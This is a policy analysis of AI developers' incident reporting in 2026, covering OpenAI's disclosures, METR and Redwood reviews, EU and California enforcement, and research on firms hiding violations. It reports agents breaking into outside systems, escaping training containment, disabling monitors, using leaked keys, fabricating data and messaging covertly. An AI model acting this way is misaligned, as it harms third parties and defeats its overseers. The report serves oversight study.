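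According to OpenAI's statement in Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the slowest track. The Medicare break-in would presumably have joined it, so neither the six-day nor the twelve-day target would have applied to the two break-ins that drew the most criticism. The need to investigate carefully and let the victim fix the vulnerability before publication supports a flexible publication date, but it doesn't justify leaving out a deadline for telling the victim.

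OpenAI released reports on six incidents with the rules. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, notes that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs:

- An unreleased model added unauthorised instructions to the summaries it wrote to keep track of long tasks, and some told it to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
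- During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- An internal model that was looking for earnings figures searched public code for leaked access keys and used one. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up.
- Models uploaded data to temporary file-hosting sites so that they could cite it as a source.
- Research models used an internal software repository as a message board.
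- A group of agents that had instructions to use only local files shared them through a public hosting site.

Most of these cases are failures of honesty or obedience with no obvious outside victim, and no law discussed above would clearly require a report on any of them. The leaked key is the exception that comes closest to calling for outside notice, because its owner would have wanted to replace it. By publishing such cases, OpenAI gave outsiders evidence they could not have collected themselves.

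The reported incidents were also months old. The Indian Express dates one case of uploading files to October 2025, about eleven months before publication, and the agents' file sharing to April 2026, about five months before. A company starting a reporting system can be expected to have a backlog, so these intervals are better evidence about the practice before September than about the new rules.

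A fairer test came on October 20, when OpenAI published two incidents in which coding agents had weakened its internal monitoring. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates them to October 3 and October 6, and Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) adds that OpenAI detected each on the day it happened. OpenAI published the first incident 12 business days after detecting it and the second after 10, or 11 and 9 if Columbus Day is excluded. In both cases it missed the six-day target but met the twelve-day one.

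That is a good result, and far quicker than OpenAI managed with any of the first six. It is also the easiest kind of case, because the agents acted inside the company, monitors caught them at once and no third party needed a warning. Whether OpenAI met its own target depends on which track OpenAI itself chose. A case that misses the six-day target can still be on time if staff decide that it needed a minor investigation.

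The September escape during training compares less favourably. If OpenAI first described it publicly in the October 29 post, at least 20 business days had passed, counting from the last day of September, which is too long for either track with a fixed deadline. The disclosure would comply only if the escape counted as a complex case. It may well have, since the company paused some training while it strengthened containment.

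The late-September disclosures do not show whether the targets are being met, because the Medicare case and the government websites involved third parties and so had no deadline. Hindustan Times reports Altman's remark that OpenAI had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked. He made it nine days after the rules appeared.

### Tens of thousands of events under investigation

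Tens of thousands of events are reportedly under investigation, while OpenAI made six reports in September and two in October. This gap doesn't show that OpenAI has disclosed almost nothing, because an event under investigation is only activity that a person or system has flagged for a closer look, and most such events may turn out to be harmless. A spokesperson told Metz and colleagues that most of the activity reviewed by late September involved routine research, such as reading public web pages to answer a question.

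The figure also depends on how OpenAI counts. The agents' roughly 17,000 posts on the German wiki could count as 17,000 events, as one event per agent involved, or as a single incident. A review that counts log entries will reach a very large total even if there were only a few episodes.

Few of the events that remain after sorting would meet a legal threshold. An agent that violates a website's terms of service has misbehaved, and the site's owner may deserve a message, but the violation alone is not a serious incident under the AI Act or a critical safety incident under SB 53. By September 25, OpenAI had found grounds to notify dozens of organisations. If each organisation corresponded to one event, that would be well under 1% of the events. This percentage isn't a capture rate, because the review still had months to run and one organisation may have been affected many times.

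The figure could also be too low, because the review can only find activity that OpenAI logged and that its search methods recognise. Transluce found the attempt on the Education Department's website by looking at data on the open web. When OpenAI published the first six cases, it warned against using them to measure how often its models misbehave. To turn the tens of thousands of entries into a count of reportable incidents, someone would need to apply one definition to all of them, group entries that belong to the same incident and check a sample of the cases that OpenAI dismissed.

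## What outside reviewers and employees have been able to check

To check whether a developer followed an incident-reporting clause, someone has to compare its internal incident log with the reports it sent to authorities and victims. The developer holds both records, and anyone else needs its permission, a legal power or a job at the company to see them.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done. They planned to spend two days on site at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, after they raised questions about how it had put the data together, and they spent six days there in all. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

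The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. Six resemble questions on a list for such investigations that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about the test. All seven concern the agents, so the team had no mandate to ask who at OpenAI had received a warning or whom they told. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security compromise extended.

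OpenAI also set the dates. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had asked for a review of July 7 to 13 only, but according to Wijk and colleagues the agreed period began on June 26, so it included the June 27 alert. This made little difference, because nearly all the transcripts the team read came from July 7 or later and none of the questions covered how staff had responded.

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to request data from the company. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, and they substantially expanded and revised their report. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have published a much less complete account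 without knowing how much was missing.

They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Several said that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. This shows what staff knew by August, but they may have known less in May. A team with a wider mandate could have asked each researcher when they learned of the behavior and whether they reported it.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. The private version contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 in the public one. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because investigators who disagreed with a redaction could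 withhold the statement without revealing what OpenAI had cut.

Such a statement cannot address the investigators' own caution. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR relies on good relations with developers and doesn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Few auditors admit this kind of dependence so openly. Researchers have tested its effect on auditors in experiments.

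The investigators could not rule out that the agents had altered the message board's record, though they think this unlikely. The agents had gained administrator-level control of the system that held the board before OpenAI copied its contents. The material was too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI's statement that its security leaders were unaware of the message board on July 5 therefore rests on OpenAI's word and whatever CrowdStrike confirmed.

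### The EU's requests for information

Published accounts differ on whether the EU has opened a formal investigation. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that an investigation had begun. Fischer and Presta wrote the same in November.

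The AI Office had sent requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, named Anthropic and OpenAI as recipients in an interview with the German news agency dpa. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites Euronews' finding that both companies had first handed over documents voluntarily and that the office judged the documents insufficient. Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. In early December a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. No formal investigation was open then, though Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to start one into each company in December or January.

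The AI Office can demand whatever it needs to check compliance with Article 55, so it can ask for internal incident records. Even its preliminary requests have legal force. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request or blocking an evaluation of its model.

OpenAI and Anthropic could object that the Act exempts research and testing. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. No court has ruled on that reading. If it is wrong, the office has much weaker grounds for demanding records of what happened during a test.

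The most informative request went out on November 6. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said that the companies had been filing incident reports, but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press.

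Learning of a case from the press doesn't prove that a company broke the rules, since the event may not have been a serious incident. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, which would point to a failure of detection. But a regulator that holds the reports and has asked for the total number of incidents can nearly calculate what share of them was reported. The replies are confidential, and the Commission was still assessing them in December.

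### State attorneys general and the Senate

Fifteen state attorneys general made the first official demand in the United States in a letter of August 3 (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked OpenAI to stop the kind of test that had led to the intrusion and to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of any earlier case in which its models had entered a computer system without authorisation. The letter did not compel OpenAI to hand anything over, but a court in a later case can penalise a company that destroys evidence after such a warning.

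Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Alabama, one of the 15, opened an investigation under its consumer protection law three weeks later. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company would share a technical report with the relevant authorities. Alabama has also sent a subpoena, which OpenAI can't simply decline to answer, but the state hasn't published anything it obtained.

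Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI on September 9 on behalf of a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. According to Reuters, he asked 16 detailed questions, requested the company's policies and its records on rogue AI activity by October 1, and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the intrusion. Congress can issue subpoenas, but this letter was only a request. No reply from OpenAI appears to be public.

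California has got further. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the company had not published.

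By the end of October OpenAI had published eight reports under its own disclosure rules. Dividing eight by 80 would not give a valid reporting rate, because the rules also cover behaviour outside tests and nobody has published a definition of "lost control". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* rightly points out that the 80 are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The figure of 80 came out only because a state had the power to demand answers, and it is the closest thing to a total that any outsider has obtained from a developer.

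Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected security incidents. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company", and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. If the messages include notices to affected organisations, the state could compare their dates with OpenAI's internal records, but it would need those records too.

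OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, wrote to the press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the intrusion and would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also objected that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major developer has found. How slow the company was depends partly on when it received the demands. IBTimes UK dates a subpoena to October, but the complaint refers to "subpoenas" in the plural, so there may have been one in each month. No court has ruled on any of this.

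### Enforcing a published framework

California has not announced any fine under SB 53 for breaking a published framework. In his suit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies, but his two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and he seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still help the state's case.

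The clearest public allegation that a developer broke its framework predates the intrusion and concerns safeguards rather than incident reporting. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report.

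The Midas Project could make its case by comparing two public documents, the framework and the safety report. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's incident-reporting clause this way because neither the response plan nor any report to the state is public. A watchdog that suspected a breach would have to persuade the attorney general to investigate without having seen either record. The dispute also suggests how OpenAI might defend a missing incident report, since the words "as appropriate" in its incident section leave at least as much room for interpretation as the contested wording.

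### Resident evaluators and outside auditors

Since October, developers have begun to give outside reviewers access before an incident occurs. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff members would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. METR had much less freedom in the summer at OpenAI, which could remove any non-public information.

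METR's role is only partly comparable to a bank examiner's, because an examiner works for a regulator and can't be removed by the bank, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement. For checking incident reports, though, access matters more than status. Someone who can read internal messages and tickets can see when staff first noticed an event and compare that date with when the victim or the regulator was notified. METR has not published such a comparison of dates, and the arrangement is only weeks old.

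OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. An assessor can check incident reporting only if that is within its scope. Confidential information could include most of an incident log, so an assessor might have to publish how many reports were late without saying which ones, though outsiders would still know far more than they do now.

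The White House accord could lead to a more regular check. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what the auditors must test. Incident reporting would fit under internal controls, since auditors could test whether incidents are reported much as financial auditors test whether invoices reach the accounts. It is undecided whether the standards will include incident reporting, and the accord is voluntary.

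Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The first audits will come about two years after the incidents that led people to ask for them. If auditors test whether OpenAI and Anthropic follow their own frameworks, they will have to look at the incident sections. They could test these directly by asking for the unpublished response plan and tracing a sample of logged alerts, including ones that staff dismissed, to either a report or a recorded reason for not making one.

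### Employees as a source

Employees can read the internal plan without waiting for an audit, and some of them saw the warnings. They have also informed outsiders before the company did. The attorneys general's August letter quotes a Reuters story of July 24, in which four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices said staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous tests. The same story described earlier tests in which monitoring systems were disconnected. OpenAI published its own account of the early warnings more than a month later.

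SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or to use contracts to stop them from reporting. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to its officers and directors every quarter. Because breaking a published framework violates SB 53, an employee who knows that the company ignored its incident-response procedures can tell the attorney general. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

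SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a safety researcher, but an engineer who maintains servers and notices agents exchanging messages might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Both laws require a reasonable belief that something is unlawful or dangerous. A company may be legally allowed to keep quiet about an intrusion that falls below the reporting threshold, so an employee who reveals it takes a greater risk. SB 53 also protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with the authority to investigate. It does not protect reports to journalists, victims or outside evaluators.

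The omission of evaluators became important in a dispute at OpenAI. On October 9 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job.

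Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages, but the two are partly compatible. A company may reasonably limit what staff send to an evaluator, even one it has invited in, and a researcher may reasonably think the evaluator needs information the company would prefer to keep. If that is what happened, the policy on sensitive information in effect limited outside review.

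METR continued to work with OpenAI after the dismissals. It published its criticism of the company's monitoring later that month and became one of the embedded assessors in November. The effect on other staff is harder to observe. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Wijk and colleagues had praised the candour of the researchers they met in the summer. Staff who now worry about how they may speak to METR could answer the same questions more cautiously, and readers of the resulting report would be unable to tell whether they had.

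Internal channels like OpenAI's and Anthropic's help information move up the company, but an employee with a complaint that the leadership knew about an incident and did not notify a victim still has to go outside the company.

No published audit has compared a developer's incident log with the reports it filed. The AI Office and California are the closest to being able to make that comparison. The AI Office has incident reports and has asked for totals. In California, Cal OES receives the reports required by SB 53 and may share them with the attorney general, who already has OpenAI's figure of more than 80. Neither the AI Office nor California has the full log, and California is suing in part because OpenAI has not supplied the details.

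## Why people and organisations withhold reports

When a developer owes a report, someone inside the company has to decide to send it, and outsiders seldom learn that anyone faced that decision. Most research on such decisions comes from factories, hospitals and airlines, where researchers could check what people reported against other evidence. Economists have also worked out what a company would do if it cared only about money.

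### The arithmetic of reporting yourself

Explanations for withholding reports usually start from Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which people offend when the gain exceeds the expected punishment. Telle (2012) notes in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* that a firm in this model reports accurately only as far as doing so serves its interests.

Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company R in bad press, regulators' questions and legal work. If the company keeps quiet, the event may come out anyway, with probability p, because the victim traces it or an employee talks. The company then suffers an extra loss, made up of a fine, F, and everything else, L, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

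> R < p × (F + L)

In a hypothetical case, reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million, and concealing it would carry a 30% chance of being caught. Reporting then makes financial sense only if being caught would cost more than about $66.7 million ($20 million / 0.3). California's SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million, so the company's other losses from being caught would have to exceed about $65.7 million, and the fine would make almost no difference to its decision.

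The EU's maximum fine for large companies, 3% of turnover, changes the result. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum is $900 million, so reporting pays once p exceeds about 2.2%, even if the company would lose nothing else. If the company expects to be fined a tenth of the maximum, p has to exceed 22%. Neither California nor the EU has announced a fine for failing to report an AI incident, so companies have little to base an estimate on.

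The chance of discovery matters as much as the fine. With R still at $20 million, the loss needed to make reporting pay rises steeply as discovery becomes less likely:

| Chance that the event comes out | Loss needed to make reporting pay |
|---|---|
| 90% | $22 million |
| 30% | $67 million |
| 5% | $400 million |
| 1% | $2 billion |

An AI agent that breaks into another company's server leaves traces there, but outsiders may learn of an incident inside the developer's own network only if an employee tells them. A fine large enough to deter a developer from concealing the first kind of incident may therefore do nothing to deter it from concealing the second.

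OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly fits the model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20, by which time Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server and silence was unlikely to work. OpenAI was far slower to warn the Australian government, which did not know about the break-in at its Medicare portal. The model doesn't explain why, in October, OpenAI published two cases in which agents had weakened its internal monitoring, since hardly anyone outside the company could have found them.

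The fit is poor partly because individuals decide whether to report, and their interests differ from the company's. An engineer who reports an incident may risk a promotion or a job, but if the company is fined for not reporting, the engineer pays none of it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, whatever the reason for it, may have made reporting seem riskier to their colleagues.

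The model also assumes that the company knows it owes a report. Lawyers still disagree about whether EU law required one for the Hugging Face intrusion. A company that believes there is a 50% chance that the duty applies will halve the fine it expects, which doubles the break-even p in the $900 million example to 4.4%. Legal advice can also discourage reporting. A lawyer asked whether the law requires a report doesn't have to consider whether the victim would want one, and will also know that plaintiffs may quote the report in court.

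Some people report incidents because they think they should, even when reporting will hurt them more than any expected fine for staying silent. A model of reporting based on expected penalties leaves out this sense of duty, but a clause that relies on employees to notice and escalate incidents depends heavily on it.

Finally, the model starts with an event that the company has already discovered, but a company can also avoid deciding whether to report by not looking for incidents. Telle notes that when regulators respond to a first violation with a warning, firms have an incentive to stay ignorant of the rules and to cooperate only after an inspector catches them. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery creates a similar incentive to leave incidents undiscovered.

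### Blame, loyalty and futility

The person who first sees an incident was often involved in it. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse on a punitive hospital unit who had made a mistake: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." A nurse on a more open unit trusted her colleagues not to make her feel worse than she already did. Both nurses were concerned with how others would treat them, not with a fine. An engineer who left a test environment open to the internet and later discovered that agents had used the opening would face a similar choice about whether to report it.

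Loyalty can keep people quiet even when they have done nothing wrong. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a 1979 congressional hearing at which the president of the air traffic controllers' union warned that controllers would be very reluctant to report candidly if their reports could implicate fellow controllers or pilots. He was arguing for legal protection for his members, but the reluctance he described is plausible. Anyone at an AI company who reports that a test is out of control is also reporting on the colleagues who built it and need its results.

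People also stop reporting when they think their reports will have no effect. In the 1960s and early 1970s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, asked pilots and others to contribute to a study of near collisions. According to Eisenbraun, the contributors came to believe that the agency had kept the data from them and manipulated or omitted some of it. When the FAA proposed a new reporting programme in 1975, most aviation organisations opposed it.

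Hearing that a report led to a change can give people a reason to file one themselves. Eisenbraun describes a pilot flying towards Las Vegas on a moonless night when controllers directed him at 3,500 feet through an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. He reported it, the second such report, and the FAA changed the procedure.

Even a willing reporter can fail if the report has to pass through the person it implicates. Before a US workplace injury reaches the official log, a supervisor has to accept the worker's account, even though the injury may reflect badly on that supervisor. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI on June 27, if the on-call staff gave their advice about stopping the test to the researchers who were running it. Anthropic's policy lets staff bypass the officer in charge. OpenAI's newer channel goes to senior safety and alignment leaders, so employees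 can bypass their own managers, but it doesn't help if those leaders already know about the incident and have kept it quiet.

### Better-led hospital units recorded more errors

A low count of reported errors is an unreliable sign of safety, though it is often used as one. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found more reported drug errors in hospital units with better leadership and working relationships, the opposite of what Edmondson had expected.

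Her study covered eight units, chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have, and the rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit. Staff in units with higher error rates tended to rate their nurse manager's coaching and their unit's performance more highly (rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.76).

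Edmondson's explanation is that the detected rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Three further results support her:

- A second researcher, who had not seen the error data or the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place.
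- Errors that the investigators knew about only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that they also found in the charts, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.
- Harm from drugs that involved no human error showed no relationship with the unit characteristics she tested, so the investigators were apparently not just finding more of everything on the well-led units.

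The evidence is limited by its small sample of eight units. A direct survey measure of willingness to report also had a weaker correlation with the error rate (0.55, not significant). Edmondson acknowledges that she couldn't separate actual errors from detected ones. Good units may make fewer mistakes as well as admitting more of them. Vogus and Sutcliffe, in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, cite earlier research in which nurses' collective attention to safety improved patient safety. A low count may therefore come from a unit that makes few errors or from one whose staff are afraid to report them.

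Comparisons between AI developers are ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI has by far the most publicly known incidents, which could mean that its agents behave worst, that it runs the most agents, or that it has searched its logs harder than its rivals. Edmondson compared voluntary reports with charts, and a regulator could make a similar comparison by asking a developer how it learned of each incident. If monitors and outsiders found nearly all of the incidents and employees found almost none, staff are probably withholding reports.

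Her study should also make outside reviewers cautious. The hospital investigators were on the units every day for six months, and their counts still seem to have depended on what staff were willing to tell them. METR and Redwood Research spent only six days at OpenAI, so their findings may have depended on this too.

### Auditors whom the polluter pays

Outside checks are one remedy for withheld reports, but the outsiders may depend on the companies they check. The three investigators at OpenAI admitted that METR's wish to stay on good terms with developers had affected some of what they wrote. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how much such dependence can distort an audit, using evidence from Gujarat, India.

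Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and sent the results to the state regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could take away the licence of any auditor who filed a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price of an audit was about $480, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

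The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
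- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these repeat measurements earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers had engineers repeat readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

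The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules and not from the auditors becoming more honest. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

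Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

Under the White House accord, each of the six AI companies will choose its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did under the old rules. Gujarat already required auditor rotation and recertification, so the experiment gives little reason to trust safeguards like these.

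Other parts of the Gujarat scheme would be harder to copy. At least 34 audit firms took part each year, whereas only a few organisations can evaluate frontier AI, and METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Assigning auditors at random would therefore make little difference. Paying them from a central fund also wouldn't remove their dependence on the companies, because METR takes no fee but still needs the companies to give it access. On the other hand, a well-known evaluator has more reputation to lose from a false report than a small firm selling audits for $480.

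Repeat checks are the easiest part to transfer. A second reviewer could retrace a random sample of the alerts that the first had cleared. But unlike the Gujarat engineers, who could go back to the same chimney a few days later, the reviewer would have to rely on logs that the developer, or even its agents, may have altered.

The effect on pollution also depended on penalties. In the year before the study, about 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once on the regulator's orders. An honest audit of an AI developer would have less effect if the company expected no penalties.

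### Self-reports and inspections in Norway

Telle's study compares what firms admit with what inspectors find. In 2007 the Norwegian environmental agency began checking importers of manufactured goods from Asia, such as toys and electronics, for hazardous substances. It had about 2,000 firms to cover and knew little about which ones were breaking the rules, so it assigned checks at random within groups of similar firms.

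Between 2008 and 2010 the agency made 534 checks. In 420 of them the firm filled in a form of about eight pages and mailed it back, and in the other 114 an official visited and filled in the same form. An agency official then read each form and decided whether it showed a violation.

Agency visits found at least one violation in 54% of firms, and self-reports revealed at least one in 30%. The agency chose at random which firms to visit, so the two groups should have had about the same number of real violations. The self-reports therefore revealed about 44% fewer violating firms than the visits did. Telle's paper gives the figure as 80% fewer, but 80% is how many more violating firms the visits found.

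Firms may not have lied about every missing violation. Telle allows that some may not have known the rules well enough to recognise a breach. The agency also didn't record how serious each violation was, so the firms may have omitted mostly trivial ones. Officials can also overlook violations during a visit, so 54% may be too low.

The study also found that being checked improved later behaviour. Of the firms that the agency had checked the year before, 26% were in violation, compared with 41% of the others. A visit reduced the rate by 28 percentage points and a self-report by only 12. A letter announcing that the agency would check more firms had no measurable effect. Of the firms that received it, 41% were in violation, compared with 33% of those that did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Telle suggests this may be because the agency usually starts with a warning, so firms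 expect a second chance and can wait to comply until an inspector finds something.

The 44% figure shouldn't be applied to AI developers. Many of the Norwegian firms were small importers that might never have heard of the rules, while a frontier developer has lawyers who track changes to them. But the Norwegian firms had an easier task, because the agency sent them a form with direct questions, whereas an AI developer has to recognise and report an incident without being asked. The European AI Office's request in November for the total number of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic resembles the Norwegian form more than the ordinary reporting duty does.

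The result of the letter may matter more for AI, because SB 53 and the EU's rules are only announcements until someone inspects a developer's records. An industry executive expected the EU to begin by ordering developers to correct problems. If developers respond as the importers did, most of the improvement will come after the first real inspections.

### Firms that turn themselves in

Regulators can also reward companies that report themselves, but some US firms received significant fines after auditing their own environmental records and correcting the problems they found. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) recounts that firms called for protection after such cases, the best known of which involved Coors in Colorado. Several states responded by making documents from regular self-audits confidential, and some people proposed full immunity for firms that reported and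 corrected their violations. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a policy of incentives for firms that discover, disclose and correct their own violations.

Such leniency makes sense only if firms that report their own violations police themselves better. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that firms which voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance. They concluded that these firms had deserved the lighter treatment. Regulators already treated a self-report as a sign of good management and shifted enforcement resources away from the firms that made one.

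In a 2008 working paper, an earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short found that among facilities with clean records, those that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found no such improvement at facilities with a history of problems. A regulator would therefore be wrong to relax its scrutiny of every firm that reports its own violations, because some of those firms need the most watching.

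This finding is compatible with Telle's, because a self-report can be incomplete and still come from a company that is improving. Telle measured what firms left out when an agency told them to report, while Toffel and Short looked at what firms did after reporting voluntarily. Toffel and Short's result is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because the firms chose whether to disclose, and a company that had already decided to clean up may have been more willing to do it.

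The study gives some support for treating OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures as a good sign, but not for watching those companies less. The US environmental regulators had far more sites than they could inspect, so it helped to know which ones they could skip. California and the EU have few enough frontier developers to watch them all. The developers also have short records, so it is hard to say which of those records are clean. And if disclosure led to lighter scrutiny, a developer could regularly publish small failures and withhold the serious ones.

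### Limited immunity for pilots

US aviation offers relief from penalties to individuals who report. In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia and killed 92 people, which strengthened the case for studying human error before it caused accidents. The FAA started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also punish them. In 1976 the FAA had NASA receive the reports instead, which had no power over pilots' licences.

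Under the original terms, if anyone filed a timely report about an incident, the FAA waived penalties for everyone involved, unless the case included an accident, a crime, gross negligence or something equally serious. NASA removed the names, aiming to do so within 72 hours. According to testimony that Eisenbraun cites, the number of reports rose about tenfold. NASA was soon receiving more than 5,000 a year, although the designers had expected 2,000.

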